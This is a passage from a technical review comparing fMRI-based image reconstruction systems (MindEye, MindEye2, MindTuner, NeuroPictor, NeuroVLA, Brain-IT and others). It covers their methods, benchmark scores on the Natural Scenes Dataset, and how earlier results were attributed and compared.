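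They also repeated the test with Stable Diffusion 2.0, which uses a text network trained on different data. The Inception score was practically the same, at 74.5%. This result eases the worry about the text network. It also suggests that the generator did not limit the original system, since a newer one could not make up for poor estimates from the scan.

These checks address photographs that appear in both collections. They do not show whether the method works on kinds of pictures missing from NSD's training set, which other researchers tested later.

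### Where the Osaka scores in the Brain-IT paper come from

Beliy and colleagues list ten earlier systems trained on the full NSD data. For Takagi and Nishimoto's system, they report a PixCorr of 0.246, an SSIM of 0.410 and a CLIP identification score of 82.1%. The Osaka group did not calculate these numbers, which are identical to those in the MindEye2 paper. For that paper, Scotti and colleagues reran earlier systems from their public code on all 40 scanning sessions, and they credit the Osaka recalculation to Reese Kneeland of the University of Minnesota.

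The rerun was necessary for a like-for-like comparison. The original MindEye paper gives no PixCorr or SSIM scores for the Osaka system, and its four identification scores are quite different from the later ones. It lists 83% for both AlexNet layers, 76% for Inception and 77% for CLIP. It describes these figures as averages over four participants, but they appear to be participant 1's scores alone. In the follow-up's table, participant 1 has 83.1% and 83.0% on the middle and late AlexNet layers, 75.9% on Inception and 77.4% on late CLIP. The four-person averages would round to 82%, 82%, 74% and 77%.

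It is less clear which version of the Osaka system the rerun used. Beliy and colleagues cite the CVPR paper for their row. Scotti and colleagues cite the follow-up for the same numbers. Both works have the same two authors and the same year, so "Takagi and Nishimoto (2023)" fits either one. The scores themselves offer some help:

| Score | Original method, Osaka's calculation | Follow-up versions, Osaka's calculation | MindEye2 and Brain-IT papers |
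|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 74.3% | 84.3–86.4% | 83.8% |
| CLIP, late or final layer | 76.8% | 84.1–86.6% | 82.1% |

Both scores in the last column are much closer to the follow-up versions than to the original. This and the citation in the MindEye2 paper make it likely that the row describes a system with at least the added caption. However, the row's Alex(2) score of 78.9% is lower than the early-layer AlexNet score of any version in the follow-up, including the original. The two groups may have used different layers, and the rerun had more scanning sessions.

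If the row does describe an enhanced version, it overstates the performance of the CVPR system to which Beliy and colleagues attribute it, and the progress from that system to Brain-IT would be larger than their table suggests. The 84.3% from human raters does not resolve the question, because Scotti and colleagues attribute that figure to the original method.

### Third on SSIM and last on content

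The Osaka system's SSIM of 0.410 is the third-best of the ten earlier systems, behind MindEye2 at 0.431 and MindTuner, a 2025 system, at 0.421. Its PixCorr is eighth, but it comes last on the other six scores, including all four content scores, usually by a wide margin. Its CLIP score of 82.1% means that, on average, about 179 of the 999 alternatives rank above the right answer, compared with about 91 for Brain-Diffuser, which has the next-lowest CLIP score at 90.9%.

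Blur is a likely cause of the high SSIM. Takagi and Nishimoto described their original pictures as blurred, and SSIM tends to favour blur. MindEye2's deliberately blurry pictures are an extreme case, with an SSIM of 0.539. The explanation is weaker if the row comes from a version with captions, because those pictures were sharper. Either way, the Alex(2) and Alex(5) scores do not support the idea that the Osaka system was unusually good at layout.

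An encoder test in the MindEye2 paper, which compares reconstructions with the scan instead of the photograph, supports the same conclusion. Across the visual cortex, the correlation was 0.247 for the Osaka system, 0.373 for MindEye2 and 0.381 for Brain-Diffuser. The gap was widest in the early visual areas, which respond to simple features at particular places. In V1, the first of these areas, the Osaka system scored 0.181, about half of MindEye2's 0.364. The scores were closer in higher visual areas, at 0.288 for Osaka and 0.368 for MindEye2. If SSIM were a good guide to layout here, the Osaka system should have done relatively well in V1.

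The amount of scanning needed also fell quickly. With one hour of data from a new person, MindEye2 has a CLIP score of 79.2% and an EfficientNet distance of 0.810, close to the Osaka system's 82.1% and 0.811 with all 40 sessions.

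## MindEye, MindEye2 and MindTuner: richer image features and shared training across people

The Osaka group fitted linear models to one person at a time and represented a photograph's content with the embedding of a caption. Later groups predicted features of the photograph itself, replaced the linear models with large neural networks, and eventually trained on several people at once.

Brain-Diffuser, which Ozcelik and VanRullen posted in March 2023, was an intermediate step. According to Scotti and colleagues, it still used ridge regression, but it predicted CLIP embeddings for Versatile Diffusion, a generator that accepts both image and text embeddings. Another linear mapping, to the features of an image-compression network, produced a rough picture to guide the layout. Brain-Diffuser and the Osaka system both used linear regression on the same scans, so better target features and a different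 generator probably account for much of Brain-Diffuser's lead on the content scores.

### MindEye: a large network for each person

Scotti and colleagues released MindEye two months later. Many of its developers were volunteers who worked in public on a chat server run by the Medical AI Research Center (MedARC). The team trained a separate model for each of the four usual participants. They used a network with 940 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, to map voxels to image features.

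MindEye also predicts much richer image features than a single embedding. CLIP's image network divides a photograph into a 16 by 16 grid of patches and computes a list of numbers, called a token, for each patch. MindEye predicts all 256 of these tokens and one summary token, with 768 numbers in each. CLIP mixes information between patches, so a token describes more than its own patch, but the full set contains far more information about layout than the summary token does. When MindEye predicted only the summary token, its accuracy at matching scans with photographs fell from 82–90% to 58–61%, where each range covers the two directions of matching. That version also had a much smaller network, which may explain part of the drop.

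The team trained the network partly by contrastive learning, the method behind CLIP itself. For scan i, the main term of the loss is:

loss = −log [ exp(pᵢ·tᵢ / τ) / Σₘ exp(pᵢ·tₘ / τ) ]

Here pᵢ is the network's output for the scan, tᵢ is the CLIP embedding of the photograph the person saw, and the sum covers all photographs in the same training batch. Both p and t have length 1, so their dot product is largest when they point in the same direction. The constant τ sets how strongly close alternatives count. The loss is small only if the output is closer to the right photograph than to the others. A second term compares each photograph with all the scans. A one-way loss gave 78% accuracy in one direction of matching and only 24% in the other. The two-way loss raised these to 84% and 79%.

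For the first third of training, the team also blended pairs of scans in random proportions and trained the network to match each blend to both photographs in the same proportions. This produces new training examples without more scanning. The team then switched to softer targets that reflect how similar the photographs are, so the network is penalized less for confusing two zebra photographs than for confusing a zebra with a kitchen.

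Contrastive learning makes the network's output point in roughly the same direction as a real CLIP embedding, but does not make the two equal. The output is therefore good for finding a photograph in a set but is a poor input for an image generator. To address this, MindEye adds a "diffusion prior", a small diffusion model that generates embeddings instead of pictures. It starts from noise and, guided by the network's output, produces a set of tokens like those CLIP computes from photographs. It is separate from the image generator's generative prior. For participant 1, adding the diffusion prior raised CLIP identification from 77.3% to 95.0%.

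The diffusion prior could also add plausible content that the scan does not support. The team trained it from scratch on the NSD photographs, so it has learned which embeddings are common there and can produce a convincing embedding of an ordinary COCO scene even when the scan is ambiguous.

MindEye handles layout with a second network, which predicts the same kind of 64 by 64 latent that the Osaka group used. Decoding this latent gives a blurry picture, and the generator starts from a noisy version of it. Adding the blurry picture improved layout, raising PixCorr from 0.194 to 0.309 and Alex(2) from 91.7% to 94.7%. It barely changed content, as measured by CLIP identification, which was 94.2% without the blurry picture and 94.1% with it.

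The team also tried retrieving an image instead of generating one, using the predicted embedding to find the closest match in LAION-5B, a collection of about five billion web images. The retrieved images scored 86.1% on CLIP identification but only 0.130 on PixCorr. A real photograph of something similar can therefore score fairly well on content without reproducing the layout.

### MindEye2: one network for several brains

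MindEye needs dozens of hours of scans from everyone it is used on. To reduce this, Scotti and colleagues designed MindEye2 in 2024 so that most of the network could be shared. Only the first step is specific to a person:

m = W·v + b

Here v is the list of that person's 13,000 to 18,000 voxel responses, and m is a list of 4,096 numbers. Each person has their own W and b. The rest of the network takes m as input and is the same for everyone, so training has to find a W for each person that puts similar information in the same places in m.

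The researchers trained the whole model on seven NSD participants together, with nine examples from each in every batch. They then adapted it to the eighth, and repeated the procedure for each of the four people they tested. Unlike many earlier methods for aligning brains, MindEye2 doesn't require everyone to look at the same pictures, because it links brains through the image features that the model learns to predict from each person's scans. This suits NSD, where the training photographs are different for each person.

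Replacing the linear first step with MindEye's more complicated first layer lowered PixCorr from 0.292 to 0.225 in a test with ten sessions from participant 1. Simpler mappings are less likely to fit the noise in a scan. In a separate test, predicting the older, smaller CLIP features reduced Alex(2) from 92.7% to 84.8%, but CLIP identification only from 90.5% to 89.2%. The richer features seem to have helped layout more than content, although the team also had to change the generator for this comparison.

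Pretraining on other people's data helps mainly when the target participant has little data. For participant 1 with all 40 sessions, pretraining changes MindEye2's PixCorr from 0.376 to 0.374 and its CLIP score from 92.6% to 93.6%. With one hour of data, pretraining helps noticeably, but the number of other people seems to matter little. Pretraining on participant 5 alone gave participant 1 a PixCorr of 0.232 and a CLIP score of 82.7%, compared with 0.235 and 80.8% after pretraining on all seven others. Pretraining may mostly transfer the general relation between visual responses and image features, which one well-scanned person can provide.

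### The generator that Brain-IT reuses

MindEye2 also introduced a new image generator, built from Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), a larger relative of the model that the Osaka group used. SDXL normally generates images from text. Scotti and colleagues retrained the layers that receive the text to accept 256 CLIP image tokens instead, each with 1,664 numbers. They left text out because any text input made the pictures less faithful.

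Earlier generators of this type were usually meant to make variations on a picture. MindEye2 aimed to recover the original picture, including its layout. In MindEye2's test with true CLIP embeddings, its generator reached a PixCorr of 0.676, compared with 0.266 for Versatile Diffusion. MindEye used Versatile Diffusion, which lost much of the layout even with perfect input, and this helps explain why MindEye needed to start from a blurry picture.

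MindEye2's unrefined pictures come from the same SDXL generator, but with tokens predicted from scans, and their PixCorr is 0.278. The comparison is rough because the test photographs differ, but the gap between 0.278 and 0.676 suggests that most of the layout loss happens before the generator runs. A better decoder could therefore improve the pictures even with the same generator.

Brain-IT uses the same generator, MindEye2's SDXL model, but trains it further together with its own decoder. It also finishes with MindEye2's refinement step. Brain-IT's advantage over MindEye2 therefore does not come from a newer image model, although the extra training may contribute.

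### MindTuner: adjusting the shared network to a new person

*MindTuner* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024; presented at a conference in 2025) keeps MindEye2's pretraining but changes how the model adapts to a new person. The argument for this change starts from a 2020 experiment by Zixuan Wang and colleagues, in which people saw a target flash briefly and then moved a cursor to where it had been. Each person's errors formed a stable pattern, with distortions correlating at 0.71 within a person but only 0.22 between people. Gong and colleagues call this pattern a visual fingerprint and argue that a linear map into a shared space cannot capture all of it.

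They therefore also adjust the layers after the linear map, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that developers often use to adapt language models cheaply. It leaves a layer's weights W as they are and adds a small correction:

new weights = W + B·A

B and A are narrow matrices, and in MindTuner they reduce whatever passes through them to eight numbers. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the layer's weight matrix W has about 16.8 million weights, while B and A together have about 66,000. With so few adjustable weights, the model is less able to memorise noise in a small set of scans.

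MindTuner also has "Skip-LoRAs", which are meant to capture the non-linear part of the fingerprint. They carry the original voxel responses directly to later layers through similarly narrow matrices and a non-linear function. An extra loss term discourages them from repeating what the main path already provides.

The MindTuner team tested the method's parts on participant 1 with one hour of data. Ordinary LoRAs raised PixCorr from MindEye2's 0.235 to 0.261 and CLIP identification from 80.8% to 84.0%. Skip-LoRAs added very little, bringing the scores to 0.264 and 84.2%. Making the first step non-linear reduced PixCorr to 0.191. The results support adjusting the shared network for each person, but only weakly support the need for a special non-linear path.

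It is also unclear why LoRA helps. Gong and colleagues say MindEye2 adapts only its linear map to a new person, which would mean MindTuner adjusts more. But Scotti and colleagues contrast MindEye2 with an earlier method "restricted to only linear fine-tuning", so MindEye2 probably updates the shared network too. In that case, MindTuner may do better because it changes the shared network less.

MindTuner also changes the text used to redraw the picture. MindEye2 writes a caption from its predicted image features, so a mistake in those features usually ends up in the caption too. MindTuner instead compares the features with the names of COCO's 80 object categories and uses the best match. This can correct a wrong object, but the list comes from the same collection as the test photographs and would be less useful for pictures whose main subject is not on it.

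A single noun is also a crude description. The team reports that the system confused bears with teddy bears and cakes with pizzas. In crowded scenes, the noun was often "person", which left out the other objects. Colours were also hard to control, and the same aeroplane could come out in various colours. The team tried to predict a 16 by 16 grid of colours from the scan, but the grid was only slightly better than the blurry picture, and using it to guide a generator often made the results worse.

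### Scores with 40 hours and with one hour

Each system's main experiment uses the usual four participants. The scores for Brain-Diffuser and MindEye come from the rerun by Scotti and colleagues. Gong and colleagues compared MindTuner with the published MindEye2 results. "One hour" means the new person's first session, with 750 showings of photographs.

| System | Data from the person | PixCorr | Alex(2) | Inception | CLIP | EfficientNet distance (lower is better) |
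|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-Diffuser | 40 hours | 0.273 | 94.4% | 91.3% | 90.9% | 0.728 |
| MindEye | 40 hours | 0.319 | 92.8% | 94.6% | 93.3% | 0.648 |
| MindEye2 | 40 hours | 0.322 | 96.1% | 95.4% | 93.0% | 0.619 |
| MindTuner | 40 hours | 0.322 | 95.8% | 95.6% | 93.8% | 0.612 |
| MindEye2 | 1 hour | 0.195 | 84.2% | 81.2% | 79.2% | 0.810 |
| MindTuner | 1 hour | 0.224 | 87.8% | 84.8% | 83.5% | 0.780 |

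With 40 hours of data, the three later systems score similarly. MindEye2 is slightly behind MindEye on CLIP identification, and MindTuner leads MindEye2 by less than one percentage point on each of the two-way scores where it is ahead. By these measures, progress with full data nearly stopped between 2023 and 2025, although the two-way scores are too close to their maximum to show much improvement.

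The one-hour results differ more. On CLIP identification, an average of about 208 of the 999 alternatives ranked above the right answer for MindEye2, compared with about 165 for MindTuner. MindTuner also does better at matching scans with photographs, where the average score across both directions rises from 68% to 80%. Its paper lists MindEye2's two matching scores with the old, swapped labels, and MindTuner's own labels may be swapped too, but this doesn't affect the averages.

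The introduction to the *MindEye2* paper describes the one-hour reconstructions as similar in quality to those of a single-person model trained on 40 times as much data. The scores support this only when the comparison is with the Osaka system. MindEye2 with one hour of data scores far below Brain-Diffuser and MindEye trained on 40 hours, and MindTuner closes only part of the gap. MindEye2's one-hour CLIP score also varies between people, from 74.3% for participant 7 to 82.5% for participant 5.

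The way the data are prepared slightly favours the one-hour models. Scotti and colleagues rescale each voxel using its average and spread over all the training sessions before they select the first hour for training. The models therefore benefit from a little information that would not exist after a single visit. The researchers point this out and expect the advantage to be small.

### Whether squeezing the scan into one summary loses location

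Beliy and colleagues argue that most earlier decoders have a basic weakness because they compress the scan into one global embedding before predicting any image features. The compression happens in a fully connected layer, where every output depends on every voxel. Since the brain distributes visual information over many areas, the researchers expect such a decoder to use that information poorly, and it could lose details such as location.

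The description fits the input side of MindEye2 and, with a small exception, MindTuner. Both convert all the voxels into a list of 4,096 numbers, which is all that the later layers of MindEye2 receive from the scan. The description does not fit their output side, where both predict 256 tokens that contain a good deal of information about layout. It also does not fit Brain-Diffuser or the original Osaka system, which use ridge regression to predict each image feature from the voxels with its own weights and no shared summary. But Brain-Diffuser has a lower PixCorr than MindEye2, so avoiding a summary is not enough to get the layout right.

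A summary can keep information about location. For example, one of the 4,096 numbers could record activity in voxels that respond to the upper left of the picture. MindEye2's blurry pictures come from the same summary and have a PixCorr of 0.399, so the summary must preserve a fair amount of coarse layout. It also preserves some information about which brain areas were active. When Scotti and colleagues gave the model artificial scans in which only the face-selective voxels were active, it generated faces, and with only the place-selective voxels active it generated enclosed spaces, mostly rooms.

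The criticism is more convincing as an explanation of why these systems need so much data. A fully connected layer has no built-in information about which voxels respond to the same part of the visual field, or which voxels in another brain have a similar function. The system has to learn this from each new person's data. By Gong and colleagues' count, the linear map for participant 1 has about 64 million weights, and one hour of scanning provides at most 750 responses to fit them with. Ridge regression's penalty and the pretrained network make this possible, but a decoder that is able to represent location may still learn it badly from so few examples.

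MindTuner's Skip-LoRAs partly test the effect of the global summary, because they let voxel responses bypass it. They raised PixCorr by only 0.003, but they have room for just eight numbers, too few to carry much spatial detail. Brain-IT avoids a global summary and has better layout scores, but it also uses more than twice as many voxels and about 120,000 extra photographs with predicted scans. Comparing the two systems therefore cannot show how much of the difference in layout scores is due to the summary.

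### Reconstruction within seconds at Princeton

MindEye2 was also the basis for a Princeton system that produces pictures while a person is still in the scanner. *Real-time Reconstruction of Human Visual Perception from fMRI* (Iyer, Tu and colleagues, July 2026) describes a reduced version of MindEye2 that leaves out the blurry picture, the captions and the refinement step, and shrinks the shared summary from 4,096 numbers to 1,024. The team pretrained it on seven NSD participants, then adapted it with about an hour of scans from one new participant, first author Rishab Iyer.

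Iyer's scans came from a 3-tesla scanner, a type that tens of thousands of hospitals and universities have, instead of the 7-tesla machine used for NSD. The researchers adapted the model with his first session and tested it on 50 photographs from his second. They ran the system live, but the published scores come from simulations that replayed the recorded session under different time limits.

The fastest version takes about 14 seconds to reconstruct a photograph after it appears. The system spends almost eight of those seconds waiting for the blood response. Correcting for head movement and estimating the response take less than two more, and generating the picture takes most of the rest. Waiting longer helps because responses to pictures shown close together in time overlap, and later data makes them easier to separate.

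| Analysis | Time to result | PixCorr | CLIP | Right photograph found among 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | about 15 seconds | 0.088 | 62.9% | 36% |
| Slow | 36 seconds | 0.062 | 63.7% | 58% |
| End of a scanning run | 2.7 minutes on average | 0.052 | 65.0% | 66% |
| Offline, one viewing | about a day | 0.101 | 72.1% | 76% |
| Offline, average of three viewings | about a day | 0.160 | 75.4% | 90% |

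The times for the first three rows include both searching for the right photograph and reconstructing it. Chance is 50% in the CLIP column and 2% in the last one. The fast system therefore extracts information about the photograph, but its pictures are poor. Iyer and colleagues write that the reconstructions "clearly lack a high degree of fidelity" and warn against treating them as a view of someone's inner experience. Small differences are unreliable with one participant and 50 test photographs, and the fast version may well have a higher PixCorr than the slow one by chance.

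The predicted embeddings may be more useful than the reconstructed pictures. Given two candidate photographs, the fast system chose the right one 90.6% of the time. The team suggests using the embeddings for neurofeedback, in which people see a measure of their own brain activity and learn to change it. For instance, a person could get a reward when the embeddings for two pictures move closer together.

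The researchers also tried a smaller model, which they expected to suit the limited data better. It predicts one embedding of 1,024 numbers for the whole picture and uses a different generator. Its pictures looked clearer and more natural but were less faithful to the photographs. In the offline test with three viewings, PixCorr fell from 0.160 to 0.082, and the system found the right photograph 14% of the time instead of 90%.

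Iyer and colleagues designed the system so that a newer decoder could replace MindEye2. They mention a method by Beliy and colleagues that adapts better to new people with limited data. A better decoder could improve the pictures, but it would not remove the delay in the blood response.

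## NeuroPictor and NeuroVLA: systems that group voxels by position in the brain

MindEye2 and MindTuner receive a scan as a list of numbers that doesn't show which voxels are neighbours. Two other systems from 2024, NeuroPictor and NeuroVLA, keep this information by giving their networks groups of neighbouring voxels. NeuroPictor works on a flattened map of the brain's surface, and NeuroVLA cuts the brain into cubes. Brain-IT instead groups voxels by what they respond to.

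### NeuroPictor: changing the generator's internal features

*NeuroPictor* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2024), from Fudan University in Shanghai, first turns each scan into an image. It projects activity in the visual areas of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, onto a standard flattened surface. This produces a greyscale picture of 256 by 256 pixels, in which a given pixel represents roughly the same anatomical spot in everyone. A transformer network divides the picture into a 16 by 16 grid of patches and turns each patch into a token of 1,024 numbers. It also computes one summary token for the whole picture.

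The team first trained this network on scans of about 40,000 people from UK Biobank, a large British health study. The scans had no matching photographs because the people were resting in the scanner. The network compressed each brain map into the summary token, and a second network rebuilt the map from that token. The team then trained the whole system on about 67,000 image-scan pairs from all eight NSD participants, and finally tuned it for each of the usual four.

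Pretraining on the resting scans helped most. For participant 1, PixCorr was 0.128 and the CLIP score was 86.0% without any pretraining. The resting scans raised these to 0.265 and 93.4%, and adding the other NSD participants raised them only to 0.277 and 94.5%. A transformer this large probably can't learn to decode brain maps from one person's responses to 9,000 photographs. Guo and colleagues similarly warn that such networks need a lot of data and overfit easily.

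To capture a photograph's content, NeuroPictor predicts the CLIP text embedding of its caption, as the Osaka system did. Captions leave out much of what a photograph shows, so a second branch learns a correction to the embedding.

NeuroPictor controls layout differently from the systems described so far, which usually make a rough picture and start the diffusion from it. At each denoising step, a diffusion model computes feature maps, which are grids of numbers where each position corresponds to part of the picture. NeuroPictor adds information from the scan to these grids:

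new features = F + α·Z(G)

F is what the generator computes by itself, and G comes from a trainable copy of part of the generator that also receives the scan. Z is a small layer whose weights start at zero, so the generator works normally when training begins. α sets the strength of the layout control. With α at 0, the picture follows only the predicted content, and as α rises, objects move towards their positions and poses in the original. The method adapts ControlNet, which developers use to steer image generators with sketches or depth maps.

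This design has two potential advantages. The scan influences every denoising step, whereas the noise added to a rough starting picture can obscure it. Huo and colleagues could also train the whole system, from scan to picture, together, which they expected to reduce the errors that build up when separate models feed into one another.

They also combined the content features from one scan with the layout features from another. In their examples, the generated images show the subject of the photograph seen in the first scan, arranged like the photograph seen in the second. They report no scores for this test, but the examples suggest that one branch mainly captures content and the other mainly captures layout.

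### NeuroPictor's results

NeuroPictor makes one picture per scan. Averaged over the four participants, it scores 0.229 on PixCorr, 0.375 on SSIM, 96.5% on Alex(2), 98.4% on Alex(5) and 93.3% on CLIP. It beats the published MindEye results on six of the eight standard scores, but MindEye scores higher on PixCorr (0.309) and CLIP (94.1%). Huo and colleagues attribute the low PixCorr to NeuroPictor not starting from a blurry picture. This explanation is reasonable, since blurry pictures score higher on PixCorr and NeuroPictor placed foreground objects more accurately than the 13 other systems in Xia and Oztireli's test.

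Removing the layout network reduced participant 1's PixCorr from 0.277 to 0.111 and Alex(2) from 98.8% to 75.4%. CLIP fell less, from 94.5% to 89.9%.

Without tuning for each person, the average PixCorr was 0.141 and the CLIP score was 88.9%. One network can therefore handle several brains, but tuning improves layout considerably. The team says that adapting to entirely new people remains an unsolved problem. The pictures sometimes show a cat instead of a dog or a man instead of a woman, and in complex scenes they omit objects, such as the car next to a dog.

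Beliy and colleagues calculated the stricter 1,000-way CLIP retrieval score for participant 1. NeuroPictor succeeds on 25.5% of the photographs, slightly more than MindEye2.

### NeuroVLA: cubes of brain activity and a language model

*Neuro-Vision to Language* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes the system that later papers call NeuroVLA. The group, based at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, kept the scan in three dimensions. It resized each participant's scan to the dimensions of participant 1's, then divided it into cubes of 14 by 14 by 14 (2,744) voxels, each cube about 2.5 centimetres on a side. The group discarded cubes outside the visual regions and gave the rest to a 16-layer transformer.

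The transformer produces one summary token, h, with 768 numbers. Two small networks, f and g, use it to predict the photograph's CLIP embedding, e, and its Stable Diffusion latent, z, which carries the layout:

loss = ‖f(h) − e‖² + (1/64)·‖g(h) − z‖²

The generator's third input is a detailed text prompt written by a language model. The group connected the transformer to Meta's Llama-3-8B by converting the brain features into the kind of tokens that Llama normally receives for words. It then trained the combined model on captions, questions and answers about the NSD photographs, many of them written by GPT-3.5. The combined model can also describe what a person saw or answer questions about it.

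Stable unCLIP, a diffusion model that accepts both image embeddings and text, generates the picture. It starts from a mixture of the predicted latent, ẑ, and random noise, ε:

start = (1 − β)·ẑ + β·ε, with β = 0.93

NeuroVLA uses one model for all four participants, with no participant-specific parts. It scores 0.265 on PixCorr and 97.5% on CLIP. Separate models for each participant scored 0.241 and 95.1%, so sharing one model helped a little. Replacing the cubes with a flattened list of voxels in the separate models reduced the scores further, to 0.164 and 91.8%. This is fairly direct evidence that keeping neighbouring voxels together is useful.

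NeuroVLA also works well from a single viewing of each test photograph instead of an average of three. With a single viewing, its PixCorr was 0.257 and its CLIP score was 95.3%, compared with 0.255 and 91.6% for MindEye.

### Grouping by position or by function

Neighbouring voxels often respond similarly, but voxels that are far apart can also respond to the same part of a picture. The right half of the brain processes the left half of the visual field, and *Visual field map clusters in human frontoparietal cortex* describes complete maps of that half in two separate areas, V1 and V3A. If a giraffe's head appears at the upper left of a picture, a voxel in V1 and another in V3A, perhaps four centimetres away, can therefore both respond to it.

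Grouping by position puts these voxels in different patches, while grouping by function can put them together. Combining their responses is useful because fMRI is noisy. If both responses contain the same signal plus independent noise, averaging them reduces the noise by about 29%.

Voxels that are close together can also respond to different parts of the picture. Much of V1 lies in a deep fold, where the lower bank responds to the top of the visual field and the upper bank to the bottom. The banks face each other, so one of NeuroVLA's cubes can easily contain voxels for both the top and bottom of the picture. NeuroPictor's flattened map separates the banks.

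A transformer can learn to combine distant patches and to separate the voxels within one patch, so a system that groups voxels by position can still use their function. However, it has to learn the connections from limited data. Position is easier to determine than function, because an anatomical scan is enough to place a voxel on a brain map, whereas finding out what it responds to requires recordings of the person looking at pictures.

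Grouping by position also assumes that the same place in the brain has much the same function in different people, which is only roughly true. *Linking individual differences in human primary visual cortex to contrast sensitivity* reports that, among 29 people, the part of V1 covering the centre of vision ranged from 832 to 1,776 square millimetres per hemisphere. *Bayesian analysis of retinotopic maps* found substantial differences between people in how visual maps lie on the brain's folds. *The Human Connectome Project 7 Tesla retinotopy dataset* reports that the boundaries of early visual areas remain slightly out of place in some people even after advanced alignment. *HAVIR* (2025) argues that fitting brains to a standard template can blur these boundaries and make reconstructed images worse. NeuroVLA's method is cruder than a template, because resizing a scan does not line up the folds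 inside it.

Some of NeuroPictor's developers later reported a related problem in *The Pictorial Cortex* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Their plot of two participants' responses shows that scans on a common surface still cluster by person, not by photograph. They criticise NeuroPictor for combining the effects of the photograph, the person and the particular viewing in a single representation, which encourages it to memorise individual quirks.

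A flat map may be the better format for a system that groups voxels by position. In *Scaling Vision Transformers for Functional MRI with Flat Maps*, Lane, Tripathy and colleagues (2025) trained similar networks on flat maps, on cubes and on averages over 400 brain regions. Flat maps did best at decoding what people were doing or seeing, in tests on people whose scans the team had not used to train the classifiers. However, the networks only chose a category, such as "zebra" or "pizza", and did not reconstruct pictures. Beliy and colleagues compared grouping by position with grouping by function inside Brain-IT and found a small advantage for function on most scores.

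The Brain-IT paper also argues that NeuroPictor and NeuroVLA struggle with local detail because they "predict a single global image representation". This describes NeuroVLA well, since all its layout predictions pass through 768 numbers. It is less accurate for NeuroPictor, which uses all its patch tokens and predicts a 64 by 64 grid of features. But NeuroPictor mixes the tokens together before it forms the grid, so no part of the brain map is linked separately to a part of the picture. One of NeuroPictor's own tests supports the general concern about summaries, since using only the summary token lowered participant 1's PixCorr from 0.265 to 0.139 in versions without pretraining on the other NSD participants.

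### Why NeuroVLA leads on CLIP but not on PixCorr

NeuroVLA's CLIP score of 97.5% is the highest in the Brain-IT paper's comparison, ahead of Brain-IT itself. On average, only about 25 of the 981 alternatives match better than the right answer. Yet its PixCorr of 0.265 is well below MindEye2's 0.322. Removing parts of NeuroVLA and NeuroPictor helps explain the difference:

| Picture scored | Participants | PixCorr | CLIP |
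|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroVLA | Average of four | 0.265 | 97.5% |
| NeuroVLA without the language model | Average of four | 0.263 | 96.1% |
| NeuroVLA without the predicted latent | Average of four | 0.093 | 95.7% |
| NeuroPictor | Participant 1 | 0.277 | 94.5% |
| NeuroPictor without the layout network | Participant 1 | 0.111 | 89.9% |
| Most similar training photograph | Participant 1 | 0.133 | 98.3% |

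Without the predicted latent, NeuroVLA loses most of its PixCorr but still has a higher CLIP score than any other system before Brain-IT. The language model adds 1.4 points to CLIP but almost nothing to PixCorr. A text prompt can specify two giraffes in a field, but it is a poor way to specify where each one stands.

The choice of β also favours content. Shen and colleagues found that PixCorr peaks at intermediate values, while CLIP improves as β rises. At 0.93, the predicted latent has a weight of only 0.07, but large areas can still be recovered because the noise averages out over them. If the latent and the noise vary by similar amounts, averaging over a block of 16 by 16 latent positions reduces the noise from 0.93 to about 0.06, while a block of 4 by 4 leaves it at about 0.23. The generator may therefore recover a broad area of sky from the starting mixture but not a giraffe's head,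 which fits NeuroVLA's low overlap for foreground objects in Xia and Oztireli's test.

Part of NeuroVLA's lead on the CLIP score may come from its training. It was trained to predict embeddings from a CLIP network called ViT-L/14, and the standard score uses the same network, according to Scotti and colleagues. But this can't explain all of its results, because NeuroVLA also has the best Inception score of the earlier systems, at 96.8%. Its EfficientNet distance is slightly worse than MindEye2's (0.633 against 0.619), so it doesn't lead on every measure of content. Beliy and colleagues give no 1,000-way CLIP result for NeuroVLA, so its CLIP lead is based on a test where scores are already close to the maximum.

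For the last row of the table, Huo and colleagues used the features of each test photograph to find the most similar picture among participant 1's training photographs. This is not decoding, because the search uses the original photograph. The retrieved photographs show other scenes, yet they score 98.3% on CLIP, higher than any reconstruction system in the comparison, with a PixCorr of only 0.133. MindEye's retrieved web images showed a similar but less extreme pattern.

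Layout and content also depend partly on different areas of the brain. The NeuroPictor team replaced some of participant 1's brain map with participant 2's. Replacing V1 reduced PixCorr from 0.277 to 0.176 but CLIP only from 94.5% to 93.0%. Replacing a similar amount of higher visual cortex reduced PixCorr less, to 0.219, and CLIP much more, to 82.5%. Huo and colleagues suggest that the lower visual areas may be more alike across people. But the drop in PixCorr suggests that V1 differs between people, since even small differences between two people's visual maps could put objects in the wrong place.

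## How Brain-IT works and what each part contributes

Brain-IT groups voxels by function, which requires information about what each voxel responds to. This information comes from the Universal Brain Encoder, a separate model that the Weizmann group built earlier. The code that Beliy and colleagues released first trains this encoder, then uses it to sort the voxels into clusters and to predict scans for extra photographs, and finally trains the decoder.

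### A learned description of each voxel

Most encoders predict a whole scan at once and work for one person. *The Wisdom of a Crowd of Brains* (Beliy, Wasserman and colleagues, 2024) describes one that predicts a single voxel at a time. It takes a photograph and the voxel's embedding, a list of 256 numbers, and returns the voxel's predicted response. Each voxel in each participant has its own embedding, while all voxels and participants share the remaining weights. The embeddings start out random and training adjusts them, so they must come to hold whatever distinguishes one voxel from another.

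The photograph first goes through DINOv2, a vision network that learned from images without labels. DINOv2 divides the picture into patches, and the encoder collects features for each patch from five of its layers. The earliest of these describes simple visual details and the last is closer to describing objects. For each layer, the encoder then takes a weighted average over the patches, an operation known as attention:

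s = Σ wₚ·fₚ, where wₚ = exp(q·kₚ) / Σₘ exp(q·kₘ)

Here fₚ is the list of features for patch p, kₚ is computed from those features and the patch's position, and q is computed from the voxel's embedding. A patch has a large weight when q·kₚ is large. For a voxel that responds only to the upper left of a picture, nearly all the weight should go to the patches there. A voxel that responds to faces anywhere needs weights that are spread more evenly or are largest wherever the face appears.

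A small network processes the average from each layer. The encoder then combines the results, xⱼ, from all five layers:

predicted response = Σⱼ (u·gⱼ)·xⱼ

In this formula, u is the voxel's embedding and gⱼ is a learned vector for feature j. For a voxel that responds to edges, u·gⱼ should be large mainly for features from the early layers.

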